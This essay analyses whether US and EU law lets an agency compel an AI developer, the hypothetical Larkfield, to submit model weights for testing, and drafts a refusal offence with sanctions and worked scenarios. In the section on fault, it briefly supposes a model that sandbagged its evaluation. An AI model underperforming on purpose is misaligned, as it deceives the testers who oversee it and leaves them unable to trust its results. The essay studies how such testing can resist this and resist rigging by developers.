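Suppose a new law lets a government agency demand a model's weights for testing. On 1 March the agency demands the weights of an unreleased model from the invented developer Larkfield. Larkfield must hand them over by 11 March or pay $100,000 for each day it is late. No American or EU court appears to have ruled on such a demand, so any prediction of the outcome has to draw on cases from other industries, involving plumbers, junkyards, motels and pesticides.

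| Right | Effect on the demand for weights | Settled law | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from unreasonable searches (US) | Narrows it | A business must have a chance to contest an inspection before it is punished for refusing | Weights get the same protection as business records |
| Self-incrimination (US and EU) | Leaves it alone | US corporations have no privilege; companies under EU investigation must hand over existing documents | Weights count as existing material |
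| Trade secrets as property (US) | Narrows what the agency may do with the weights | Disclosing secrets after promising confidentiality can be a taking of property | Weights qualify, and confidential testing takes nothing |
| Freedom from compelled speech (US) | Probably leaves it alone | Compelled opinions get more protection than compelled facts about a product | Handing over weights in confidence is not speech |
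| Privacy, proportionality and judicial review (EU) | Narrows it | A company must be able to challenge a demand without breaking it first | A court might require testing on the developer's premises instead |

### Searches of business premises

In September 1975, a federal safety inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the employees' work area. Nobody had complained about the company; the agency had picked it through its selection process. The owner asked whether the inspector had a search warrant and turned him away when he said no.

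In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a federal statute that let inspectors enter business premises without a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes.

But the warrant the Court required is easy to get. The agency can show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often the agency wants to inspect them. It doesn't need evidence that the business has broken a rule.

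This helps an agency that wants to test models before it has any reason to suspect them. A plan to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably be neutral enough, but a decision to test Larkfield because its chief executive had criticised the president would not be.

### Review before punishment

A group of motel owners sued Los Angeles over a law that required hotels to record details about their guests, including names, number plates and payment methods, and to show the records to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, and the police could make the arrest on the spot.

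In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down a city ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest registries on demand. The Court held that a business must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review such a demand before it is penalized for refusing. Under the ordinance, even if police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing, its operator could refuse another search only by risking arrest.

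The protection need not slow an agency down much. The Court suggested that an officer could issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause to suspect a violation. A hotel that objected could ask a judge, who could be an administrative law judge, to cancel the subpoena. The Court expected few hotels to do so. If an officer reasonably suspected that the hotel would alter its records before the hearing, the officer could guard them until then.

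*Patel* fits the demand for weights better than *Barlow's* because it concerned handing over records, not just admitting an inspector. The agency could probably demand the weights by subpoena, without a warrant. Under older cases on subpoenas, the demand would have to fall within the agency's powers, be specific enough to follow and seek something reasonably relevant to the inquiry. Larkfield would need a realistic chance to dispute those points within the ten days, and a judge could order it to preserve the model during the dispute.

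The daily fine raises a harder question. Suppose Larkfield asks a judge on 8 March to cancel the demand, and the judge rejects its arguments on 8 April. By then Larkfield is 28 days late in complying. If the agency can collect $2.8 million for those days, Larkfield must pay for the time it took to get the review that *Patel* guarantees.

*Patel* does not address whether a fine may build up while a judge considers an objection. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state could not set penalties so severe that companies would be afraid to challenge a law in court. But in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a scheme under which companies that ignored orders to clean up pollution could owe up to $37,500 a day. A judge could impose the fine only if the company had defied the order wilfully and without sufficient cause, so a company with a reasonable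 objection had some protection.

An AI law with a similar exception would probably survive a legal challenge, and would be even more likely to if the fine started only after the judge had ruled. The penalty provision in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill looks vulnerable because it has neither protection and sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. The same 28 days would cost Larkfield at least $28 million.

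Drivers get no hearing before they have to decide whether to take a breath test. But a copy of a model's weights is more like the blood sample in *Birchfield* than a breath test, because the agency can keep the copy.

### Is AI development a closely regulated industry?

American courts allow some inspections without a warrant or prior review if the business belongs to a "closely regulated" industry. The government may argue that AI development is one.

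The leading case began in November 1982, when five police officers arrived at Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where he took cars apart and sold the parts. They asked for his licence and his record of the vehicles in the yard, but he had neither. They checked the identification numbers of several vehicles and parts against a police computer and found that some had been stolen.

The Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed the search. The majority reasoned that owners in closely regulated industries have less reason to expect privacy, but it set three conditions for inspecting them without a warrant:

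- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The statute must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting when, where and what officials may search.

The newness of AI development wouldn't prevent it from counting as a closely regulated industry. The *Burger* opinion quotes an earlier decision that it would be absurd to exempt an emerging industry such as nuclear power, which has enormous potential dangers, from warrantless inspections merely because its regulation was recent. A model that can help someone attack a power grid arguably poses a similar danger.

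*Patel* makes the argument harder. The majority counted only four industries that the Court had recognised as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public, and partly because hotels were regulated much like other businesses. In *Opinion analysis*, Little writes that the Court appeared to be restricting the whole doctrine.

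A dangerous industry may not qualify for warrantless inspections unless it is also extensively regulated. Burger needed a licence to run his junkyard, had to keep detailed records and knew that the police could inspect them. American AI developers need no comparable licence, and Akerman says their industry has largely operated under voluntary commitments. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) argues that the June executive order is less voluntary than it claims, because the government can threaten developers with export controls. Even so, developers can't learn from that threat when inspectors will come or what they may examine, as junkyard owners could from the New York statute.

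If Congress created a licensing system with regular inspections, the answer might change. Critics of the doctrine worry that a government could weaken an industry's privacy just by regulating it more. The Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative law firm, made this complaint in a brief for Frank Thompson, a Maine lobster fisherman. The state tracks his boat by satellite at all hours, including on personal trips, and a federal appeals court had accepted that lobster fishing is closely regulated. Thompson asked the Supreme Court in March to hear his case (docket for *Thompson v. Wilson*, 2026).

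Other courts are more hesitant. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court sent the case back to a trial judge to decide whether a business covered by Kansas's Pet Animal Act was closely regulated.

Larkfield could win even if the courts added AI to the list of closely regulated industries, where some warrantless inspections are allowed. In *Burger*, surprise was essential because stolen parts move quickly through a junkyard. An agency that gives ten days' notice has given up surprise, so it would struggle to explain why it couldn't also allow a hearing before the inspection. The warrant exception would be more useful for an unannounced visit to check whether a developer had swapped one model for another.

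### Self-incrimination

In the United States, Larkfield could not withhold its weights on the ground that they might prove it had broken a safety rule. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. The Court reasoned that the privilege is personal, and that a corporation owes its existence and special powers to the state, which may investigate whether it has abused them. The same decision confirmed that corporations have some protection against unreasonable searches, so Larkfield can still rely on *Patel*.

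Larkfield also can't avoid the demand by leaving the weights with an engineer who fears self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if doing so is self-incriminating. However, prosecutors may not tell a jury that that person handed over the records. The engineer can still refuse to answer incriminating questions, but Larkfield must then find someone else to answer for the company.

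EU law gives companies slightly more protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission had ordered Orkem, a French chemical company, to answer questions about a suspected cartel among plastics makers. The Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove that it broke the law. But the Commission may not force a company to admit a violation that the Commission has to prove. The Court therefore cancelled some of the questions, including ones about the purpose of the companies' conduct.

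If courts apply *Orkem* to the AI Act, which seems likely but is untested, the Commission could demand Larkfield's weights, its test logs and the date of each test. It could not make Larkfield answer "Why did you hide the power-grid result?", because answering directly would mean admitting that it hid the result.

People have a stronger right to silence than companies do. Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider dealing and €50,000 for failing to cooperate after he declined to answer its questions. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a regulator may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could establish their liability for an offence that carries criminal or similarly severe penalties. The right does not excuse someone who refuses to attend a hearing or deliberately delays it.

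DB's right to silence would matter if an AI law threatened engineers or executives with punishment, but it would not let them withhold the weights. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that the right to silence generally does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as breath and blood samples. In *O'Halloran*, it allowed the state to compel even a spoken answer from a car's keeper.

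### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency so it could sell pesticides. The company objected when the law let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

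The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

| Date of submission | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No firm promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency would protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data under stated conditions | No |

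The government could require safety data from Monsanto in return for permission to sell pesticides, so long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate public interest. Monsanto remained free not to sell them.

Weights should qualify as a trade secret if the developer keeps them confidential, since a competitor who copied them could offer the same model without paying to train it. But *Monsanto* suggests that Larkfield loses no property merely because the agency tests the weights confidentially. A taking would be more likely if the agency promised confidentiality and then gave the weights to a rival or published them.

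Even then, the usual remedy is compensation. The Court refused to block the pesticide law because Monsanto could sue the government for any loss. Larkfield therefore couldn't normally use the Takings Clause to avoid the deadline of 11 March. Its right to compensation would be less clear after a theft by hackers, which might count as a security failure rather than a taking by the government. A statute could settle that by making the agency liable for a leak.

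Larkfield could try to distinguish *Monsanto* by relying on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that the government could not demand part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court said that selling raisins was not a special benefit from the government. But it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous products and information on their dangers. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons is more like the pesticide data in *Monsanto* than the raisins in *Horne*.

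xAI raised a takings claim against a California law, AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, as Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* explains. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI needed to show that the information was a trade secret, and the judge found its argument too abstract. A company objecting to a demand for its model weights could be much more specific about what it stood to lose.

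### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship, and technology companies have used it to challenge two California disclosure laws.

The first case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), concerned a California law that made social media companies report to the state on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

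xAI's suit against AB 2013 has gone differently so far. The law lists 12 topics that a summary must cover, including the sources of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints. In a ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help customers decide whether to use or rely on a model.

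Bernal refused in March to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so a later court could still find the law unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

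In November, the Ninth Circuit also temporarily blocked part of California's climate disclosure laws. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but not indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. If the judges in xAI's case make a similar distinction, a duty to list data sources will be easier to defend than a duty to publish a forecast of catastrophic risk.

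Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They discuss *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute about an encryption program in which a trial judge treated source code as speech. On their reading, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. The same reasoning would probably leave weights unprotected, since they are billions of numbers that nobody can read. However, *Bernstein* isn't binding, and a developer such as Larkfield could reply that it trained its model to express particular values.

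The First Amendment seems unlikely to defeat the demand, because even if a court accepted that weights are speech, giving them to an agency in confidence would not make Larkfield tell the public anything. The question would be harder if a law required Larkfield to publish the weights, or banned it from releasing its model until it complied. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a release ban as a "prior restraint", meaning a restriction on speech before it happens, but to allow one that includes adequate procedural safeguards. Scher works at MIRI, which favours strict controls on AI, so developers' lawyers may be more doubtful that courts would allow such a ban.

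### Privacy, proportionality and judicial review in the EU

Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, the home and communications. Companies get some of this protection for their offices, but less than a person gets at home. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice held that competition inspectors do not need a judge's approval to enter, as long as a court can fully review the inspection afterwards. But it annulled two of the inspections at the German railway company because the Commission had told its inspectors in advance about a separate suspicion that the original order did not cover.

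Officials don't enter a developer's premises when they demand that it send weights, so the privacy of premises matters less than in an on-site inspection, but the principle about scope still seems relevant. If the agency obtained Larkfield's weights to test for cyberattacks, Larkfield could object to officials searching them for evidence of copyright infringement.

Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy before a court. In *Berlioz* (2017), Luxembourg had fined a company €250,000 for refusing to answer part of a request for tax information. The Court of Justice held that the company could challenge the request itself when it appealed against the fine. In *État luxembourgeois v B* (2020), the Court went further and held that a company holding such information must be able to challenge the demand directly, without first having to disobey it and risk a penalty.

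This comes close to *Patel*, except that in the EU, asking a court to cancel a demand does not normally suspend it. Larkfield would need a separate interim order, for which it would have to show that it had an arguable case, that the matter was urgent and that its interests outweighed the public's.

Article 52 of the Charter requires any limit on these rights to be proportionate, meaning that it must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. Meta invoked this principle in 2020, when the Commission demanded a large number of internal documents and threatened a penalty of €8 million a day. Meta said that many of the documents were irrelevant and contained private information about its employees. The president of the EU's General Court suspended part of the demand until the parties arranged to put sensitive documents in a virtual data room, where a limited number of Commission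 staff could examine them with Meta's lawyers present. In 2023 the General Court rejected Meta's challenge, finding that the data room had helped make the demand proportionate, and Meta appealed.

By analogy, a court might let the agency test Larkfield's model but not take a copy of the weights, if officials could run the same tests in Larkfield's building. The agency would have a better case for taking a copy if it suspected Larkfield would substitute a different model, or if its tests used classified information it couldn't bring into a private office. The EU's confidentiality rules for outside experts would also strengthen its case, though the weights could still be stolen.

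Ten days would also be hard to justify if the agency had no secure computer ready to receive the weights. Larkfield would have a stronger argument on urgency against the transfer than against the fine, because a court can order the agency to repay $2.8 million but can't undo the theft of a model.

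## What a refusal offence for AI developers would have to specify

A law on access could be bad even if it survived every court challenge. Before drafting one, legislators have to decide whether a developer should be penalised for refusing a test when nobody has shown that its model is dangerous. If so, they have to define the offence precisely enough for developers to know when they are committing it.

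### The case for penalising refusal by itself

If refusing a test carries no penalty, the developers that expect bad results have the most reason to refuse, and evaluators mostly test the models that need it least. Drunk drivers likewise have reason to refuse a breath test when the penalty for refusing is less than the expected penalty for failing (R < pF).

Refusal is also easy to detect. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, list the submission of a model for review before release among the things a regulator can verify fairly easily. It is much harder to check whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises. They add that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. They don't discuss penalties for refusal, but their reasoning supports them, because an open refusal is usually made in writing, while a hidden capability may never be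 discovered.

MIRI makes two further arguments for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The government would learn what companies are building, and compulsory disclosure would set a precedent for imposing costs, "even small ones", on AI development. The first argument should appeal even to people who fear unnecessary rules, because officials who know little about models are likely to write bad rules. The second will persuade only people who already want the government to be able to slow AI down.

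Publicising refusals may not be enough to replace a penalty. If customers assumed the worst about any developer that refused, those with good results would agree to testing, then those with middling results, until only those with the worst results still refused. Economists call this unravelling. It works best when the people drawing the inference also bear the risk, but a bank that wants a good coding model may not care much whether the same model could help a stranger cause a regional blackout.

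### The case against

A developer that refuses a test has not yet hurt anyone, and a penalty could punish reasonable caution. For example, a small company with a harmless model may refuse because a leak of its weights would end the business.

The danger may also be exaggerated. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues write that people feared in 2010 that amateurs would use synthetic biology to create new pathogens, but that the doomsday scenarios failed to materialise. They also examined a claim that chatbots had helped students find out how to cause a pandemic, and found that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers. That comparison concerned much older models. It also supports testing, because the only way to learn whether a model adds anything to Wikipedia is to compare them.

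It is harder to deal with developers that comply formally but reveal little. Guha and colleagues warn that rules risk becoming "window dressing" if they are written without considering whether anyone can carry them out. To avoid a penalty for refusal, a developer might hand over a login, the customer version of the model and 40,000 pages of documents, from which the government would learn very little. Guha and colleagues also thought that no US agency was well placed or funded to audit AI. Their essay predates CAISI, which has eased the shortage of testers but not ended it.

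The most serious objection to compulsory testing is that it could give false assurance. A compulsory government test carries more authority than a voluntary one, so a clean result from a weak test could make ministers, customers and juries less careful than if there had been no test. A law can reduce this risk by forbidding developers to advertise a result as a safety certificate and by requiring evaluators to state what they could not check.

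The case for penalising refusal seems stronger only if the test has a fair chance of finding something and the developer can allow it without exposing its secrets. Whether both conditions hold depends on how the law defines the offence.

### A draft offence

This draft borrows from the laws and bills in earlier sections. The numbers of days are illustrative.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Who may demand access | A government testing institute, which may appoint outside experts |
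| Trigger | A planned release, a serious incident, or selection under a neutral published plan |
| Material | The version named in the demand, with whatever depth of access the stated purpose requires |
| Deadline | 10 working days to provide access; the institute then has 20 working days to test |
| Obstruction | Delay, restriction, missing or false information, destruction of the model, or substitution |
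| Fault | Negligence for the company; knowledge for individuals |
| Excuses | Impossibility the developer did not cause, an unready institute, or a security risk the institute will not reduce |
| Review | A judge rules within 10 working days; no penalty builds up meanwhile, and the model stays unreleased |
| Who is liable | The company, and anyone who knowingly ordered or carried out a deception |

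#### Who may ask, and when

MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework would require developers to give "qualified testers and auditors" the access they need. Letting every qualified auditor trigger penalties would be awkward, because a developer might face several overlapping demands, and an auditor it pays would have to start the case against it. Under the draft, an auditor that is refused access reports the refusal to the institute, which then makes its own demand.

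British police often need a reason to suspect a driver before they can demand a test, but the draft doesn't require suspicion because outsiders have little chance of forming one about an unreleased model. It does need to make developers notify the institute when a training run passes a set size, or officials won't know which models exist. The threshold should also count computing used in later work on the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

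Incidents during internal tests also need to count. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. But it covers only incidents outside structured testing that involve systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack, which happened shortly before the sponsors introduced the bill, might not qualify because it began inside a test of an unreleased model.

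The law should also specify that giving an evaluator access to a model doesn't count as releasing it. In AGORA's copy of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, "deploy" includes giving anyone access outside the developer's custody. Under a literal reading, a developer that had not yet complied with the bill would break it by letting METR test a model. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by excluding access given mainly for evaluation.

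#### When the clock starts

A developer can meet a deadline by sending files that don't open. The European Commission's procedural rules treat a document as not received if it is "inoperable or unusable", although the Commission must tell the sender and allow time to fix it. The draft applies the same idea to models by starting the 20 working days of testing only when the institute confirms that the access works, so a developer that stalls delays its own release.

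The institute should give the developer a written list of any defects, and the developer should get one chance, of five working days, to fix them all. With unlimited chances, a developer could draw out the process by repairing one fault at a time.

#### Fault and excuses

Negligence is a suitable standard for companies because their intent is hard to prove. The standard would not cover a developer that did not know its model had sandbagged, but a developer that had seen signs of sandbagging and did not disclose them would be withholding information, which the draft treats as obstruction.

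Security is the excuse for refusing a test that is most likely to succeed and easiest to abuse. The FRONTIER Act lets a large developer require its compliance auditor to work on site, and lets the developer restrict copying and note-taking. On-site testing removes much of the risk of theft, but a ban on notes could ruin a test involving 1,000 runs. Under the draft, the developer proposes security precautions, the institute decides on them, and the judge settles any dispute. Trade secrecy alone is no excuse if the institute is bound to confidentiality and liable for leaks.

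A developer should be able to plead impossibility if a fire destroyed its servers, but not if it deleted the model after receiving the demand. The law should also require developers to keep a restorable copy of the model for a fixed period, perhaps a year, after a demand or a serious incident.

In British drink-driving cases, the prosecution has to disprove an excuse once the driver raises it. A developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own servers, so a civil penalty could reasonably put the burden of proving an excuse on the developer. Reversing the burden would be harder to justify if someone faced prison.

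#### Review and personal liability

After *Patel*, an American law would need to let the developer contest a demand for access before being penalized for refusing it. The FRONTIER Act's procedure for emergency orders shows how quickly such a challenge could be decided. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. But an access demand needs an independent judge from the start, and under the Act the secretary can appoint the hearing officer, and courts generally can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it.

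Fines on the company are enough for delay and most refusals, but not for deception that is hard to detect. The FRONTIER Act sets a prison term of up to ten years for people who willfully direct a breach of an emergency order, as well as for those who carry it out. An access law could use the same wording, with a shorter prison term, for someone who knowingly orders that evaluators be given a substitute model.

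The Hawley-Blumenthal bill carelessly defines a developer as a "person" who, among other things, "designs, codes, produces, owns" an advanced system. An engineer who wrote part of the code could arguably owe $1 million a day for the company's refusal. The sponsors probably didn't intend that, but a court would have to work from the bill's wording.

### Four sanctions compared

A fixed daily fine is simple, and the total grows for as long as the refusal lasts. But a rich developer can calculate the cost and choose to pay it. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that companies may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, and that the same amount could bankrupt a start-up.

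A penalty set as a share of turnover adjusts to the size of the company, but the regulator needs to know the turnover, and Ofcom never obtained 4chan's figure. A cap based on last year's accounts can also be far too low for a company that is growing quickly.

A bar on release costs the developer whatever the untested model would have earned, so the penalty rises with the model's value without anyone having to calculate that value. It also keeps the model from the public until the test is over. It does not affect a model that the developer uses only internally.

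Under an adverse presumption, the law would treat an untested model as having the capability the institute wanted to test for, much as American law deems drugs adulterated when a factory blocks an inspection. Until it allowed the test, Larkfield would have to meet whatever duties apply to models that can plan attacks on power grids, such as strengthening safeguards or restricting access to vetted customers. A developer willing to accept those duties could still refuse every test, and officials would never learn what the model could do. The presumption would also have no effect if the law attached no duties to the capability.

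A bar on release seems the best main sanction. For models in internal use or already on sale, it needs to be combined with a daily payment, which should be a share of recent revenue. A presumption is useful as a temporary safeguard while the dispute continues.

Existing laws and bills rely mostly on fines, as the following table shows. The Kill Switch Act's penalties concern shutdown powers rather than access for testing, but they indicate what some members of Congress consider a serious amount.

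| Law or bill | Penalty | Does it grow with delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, roadside breath test | Up to £1,000, normally with four penalty points | No |
| Britain, second breath test | Up to six months in prison, an unlimited fine and normally a ban of at least 12 months | No |
| Canada, breath test | At least C$2,000 for a first refusal | No |
| US states, breath test | Licence suspension; a crime in some states | No |
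| US drug inspections | Nobody may lawfully sell the drugs; prosecution is possible | Yes, through lost sales |
| EU competition inspections | Up to 1% of turnover | Only through separate daily penalties |
| Ofcom information notices | Up to £18 million or 10% of relevant worldwide revenue | Yes, if Ofcom adds a daily penalty |
| EU AI Act, access to general-purpose models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Apparently not |
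| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million, only if refusal breaks the developer's own framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No separate penalty for refusal; $1 million, then $3 million, for other violations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, but doubtful for refusal alone | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day, and a bar on release | Yes |
| Warner bill | At least $100,000 a day, only after a release | Yes |
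| American AI Security Act | No fine reported; release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Not for a fine |
| FRONTIER Act, denial of access | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if wilful | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Yes |

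### What the fines would cost a large developer

OpenAI told investors in September 2026 that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the pace had not changed two months later. An unconfirmed press report, also from September, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, which may be too high. That figure is closer to Anthropic's pace. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, though the two companies calculate revenue differently.

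A developer with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in about $5.8 billion a month. A fine of $1 million a day would cost it $30 million over 30 days, or about 0.5% of its revenue for the month.

The table repeats the calculation for OpenAI at several points, using the 2024 and 2025 annual totals from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

| Revenue | Per month | 30 days at $1 million, as a share of the month | 3% of annual revenue |
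|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: $3.7 billion | $308 million | 9.7% | $111 million |
| 2025: $13.07 billion | $1.09 billion | 2.8% | $392 million |
| November 2026 pace: $50 billion | $4.2 billion | 0.7% | $1.5 billion |
| Unconfirmed September 2026 figure: $70 billion | $5.8 billion | 0.5% | $2.1 billion |

A cap of 3% of the preceding year's turnover therefore falls well below 3% of current turnover when a developer is growing fast. A fine imposed in 2026 could be at most $392 million, based on 2025 turnover. That is less than 0.6% of a turnover of $70 billion, or about 0.8% of $50 billion. The gap shrinks when growth slows, and if turnover falls, the cap exceeds 3% of current turnover.

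A daily payment based on revenue in the latest quarter would be more accurate. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter comes to about $109 million a day, so a payment of 5% would be $5.4 million. Based on its average daily revenue in 2025, the payment would be $1.8 million.

A developer would weigh the fine against only the part of its revenue that delaying one model puts at stake, because customers would keep paying for older models. Suppose the new model would add 5% to revenue of $70 billion a year, or $292 million a month. A developer that released it untested and paid a $30 million fine would still be $262 million ahead after a month, before the costs of running the model. The fine would exceed that month's gain only if the model added less than about 0.5% to revenue. A bar on release would cost the developer up to $292 million a month, though some customers would buy later.

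Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". The minimum looks too small to do that. Ninety days of it would have added $90 million, or less than 1%, to OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss, which iXBT put at $10.9 billion. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, though, 30 days would take 72% of a month's revenue. The bill also allows larger fines and bans release.

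### The draft applied to three cases

Suppose the draft is law, with a bar on release and a daily payment of 5% of recent revenue. Larkfield takes in $10 million a day. On Monday 1 March 2027, the institute demands access to Larkfield's unreleased model by 15 March, to test whether the model can plan attacks on power grids.

#### Open refusal

On 8 March Larkfield refuses, citing trade secrets, and asks a judge to cancel the demand. On 19 March the judge finds that testing in Larkfield's building would protect the secrets and orders access by 24 March. Larkfield refuses for 30 more days and then allows the testing.

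Larkfield owes $500,000 a day for those 30 days, or $15 million, and nothing for the time before the judge's deadline. The institute doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. If the model proves harmless, Larkfield may release it but still owes the money, because it chose not to comply when it could have done so safely.

#### Slow and limited access

This time Larkfield provides access on 15 March, but only to the customer version, with a cap of 200 queries a day. The institute plans 1,000 runs of about 30 queries each, which would take 150 days under the cap. On 17 March it sends Larkfield a list of defects. Larkfield lifts the cap within the five working days allowed, but says it can't supply a version without safeguards.

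Whether that is obstruction depends on whether Larkfield already has a version without the safeguards. If its own testers used one, withholding it is at least negligent, and the daily payment starts when the five days end. If none exists, Larkfield has an excuse for not providing it, but the institute can ask for permission to fine-tune the model and remove the safeguards itself. In either case, the 20 days of testing haven't begun, so Larkfield can't let them run out and then release the model.

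#### A substituted model

In the last case, Larkfield gives access on time and in full, but to an older checkpoint. The institute finds nothing alarming, and Larkfield releases the new model in April. In May an engineer tells the institute about the switch.

A law that punished only refusal would not cover this case, since Larkfield never refused. Under the draft, the institute can void the result and order Larkfield to stop offering the model until the institute has tested the right one. It then compares the file Larkfield registered with records of what Larkfield's servers ran. If someone loaded the wrong file by accident, the company pays a penalty for negligence. If a director ordered the switch, the director can face prison, and the engineer who reported it needs protection from dismissal.

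The weak point is that the institute relied on a tip from the engineer, and might never have known without it. It should check the model's fingerprint before every test, and buy ordinary access afterwards to compare the answers with those from the test. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible. It doesn't define them, but a developer would find it much harder to rig a test it couldn't recognise.

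### Developers abroad

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Other countries could claim jurisdiction on the same basis. This gives a regulator legal authority over a foreign developer, but, as 4chan has shown, that authority can achieve little when the company has no assets within the regulator's reach.

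Curl and Rozenshtein suggest acting through concentrated infrastructure when a regulator can't reach the person responsible. An access law could, for example, forbid domestic cloud companies to host or resell a model whose developer has refused a test. The rule would work for a model that needs large data centres in the regulator's country, but would work poorly for one served over the internet from another country.

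A developer's home government might also forbid it to give its weights to foreign officials. Fining a company for obeying that ban would be unfair. The draft could excuse the developer from handing over the weights but keep the bar on release. It could also accept a test in the developer's home country or a result shared by a trusted foreign institute.

### Models with published weights

Evaluators don't need permission to test a model whose weights are on the internet, but the developer may still hold useful information, such as training data and internal test results. A duty to hand over that information therefore makes sense even after the weights are published, although a duty to provide the model would add little by then.

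The duty to allow testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't take back weights it has published. The ban on releasing untested models therefore has to cover giving a model away, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does. The law also needs a large one-off penalty for publishing an untested model, because once the weights are public there is little left that daily penalties could make the developer do.

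Copies and altered versions are harder to control. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally extend to versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

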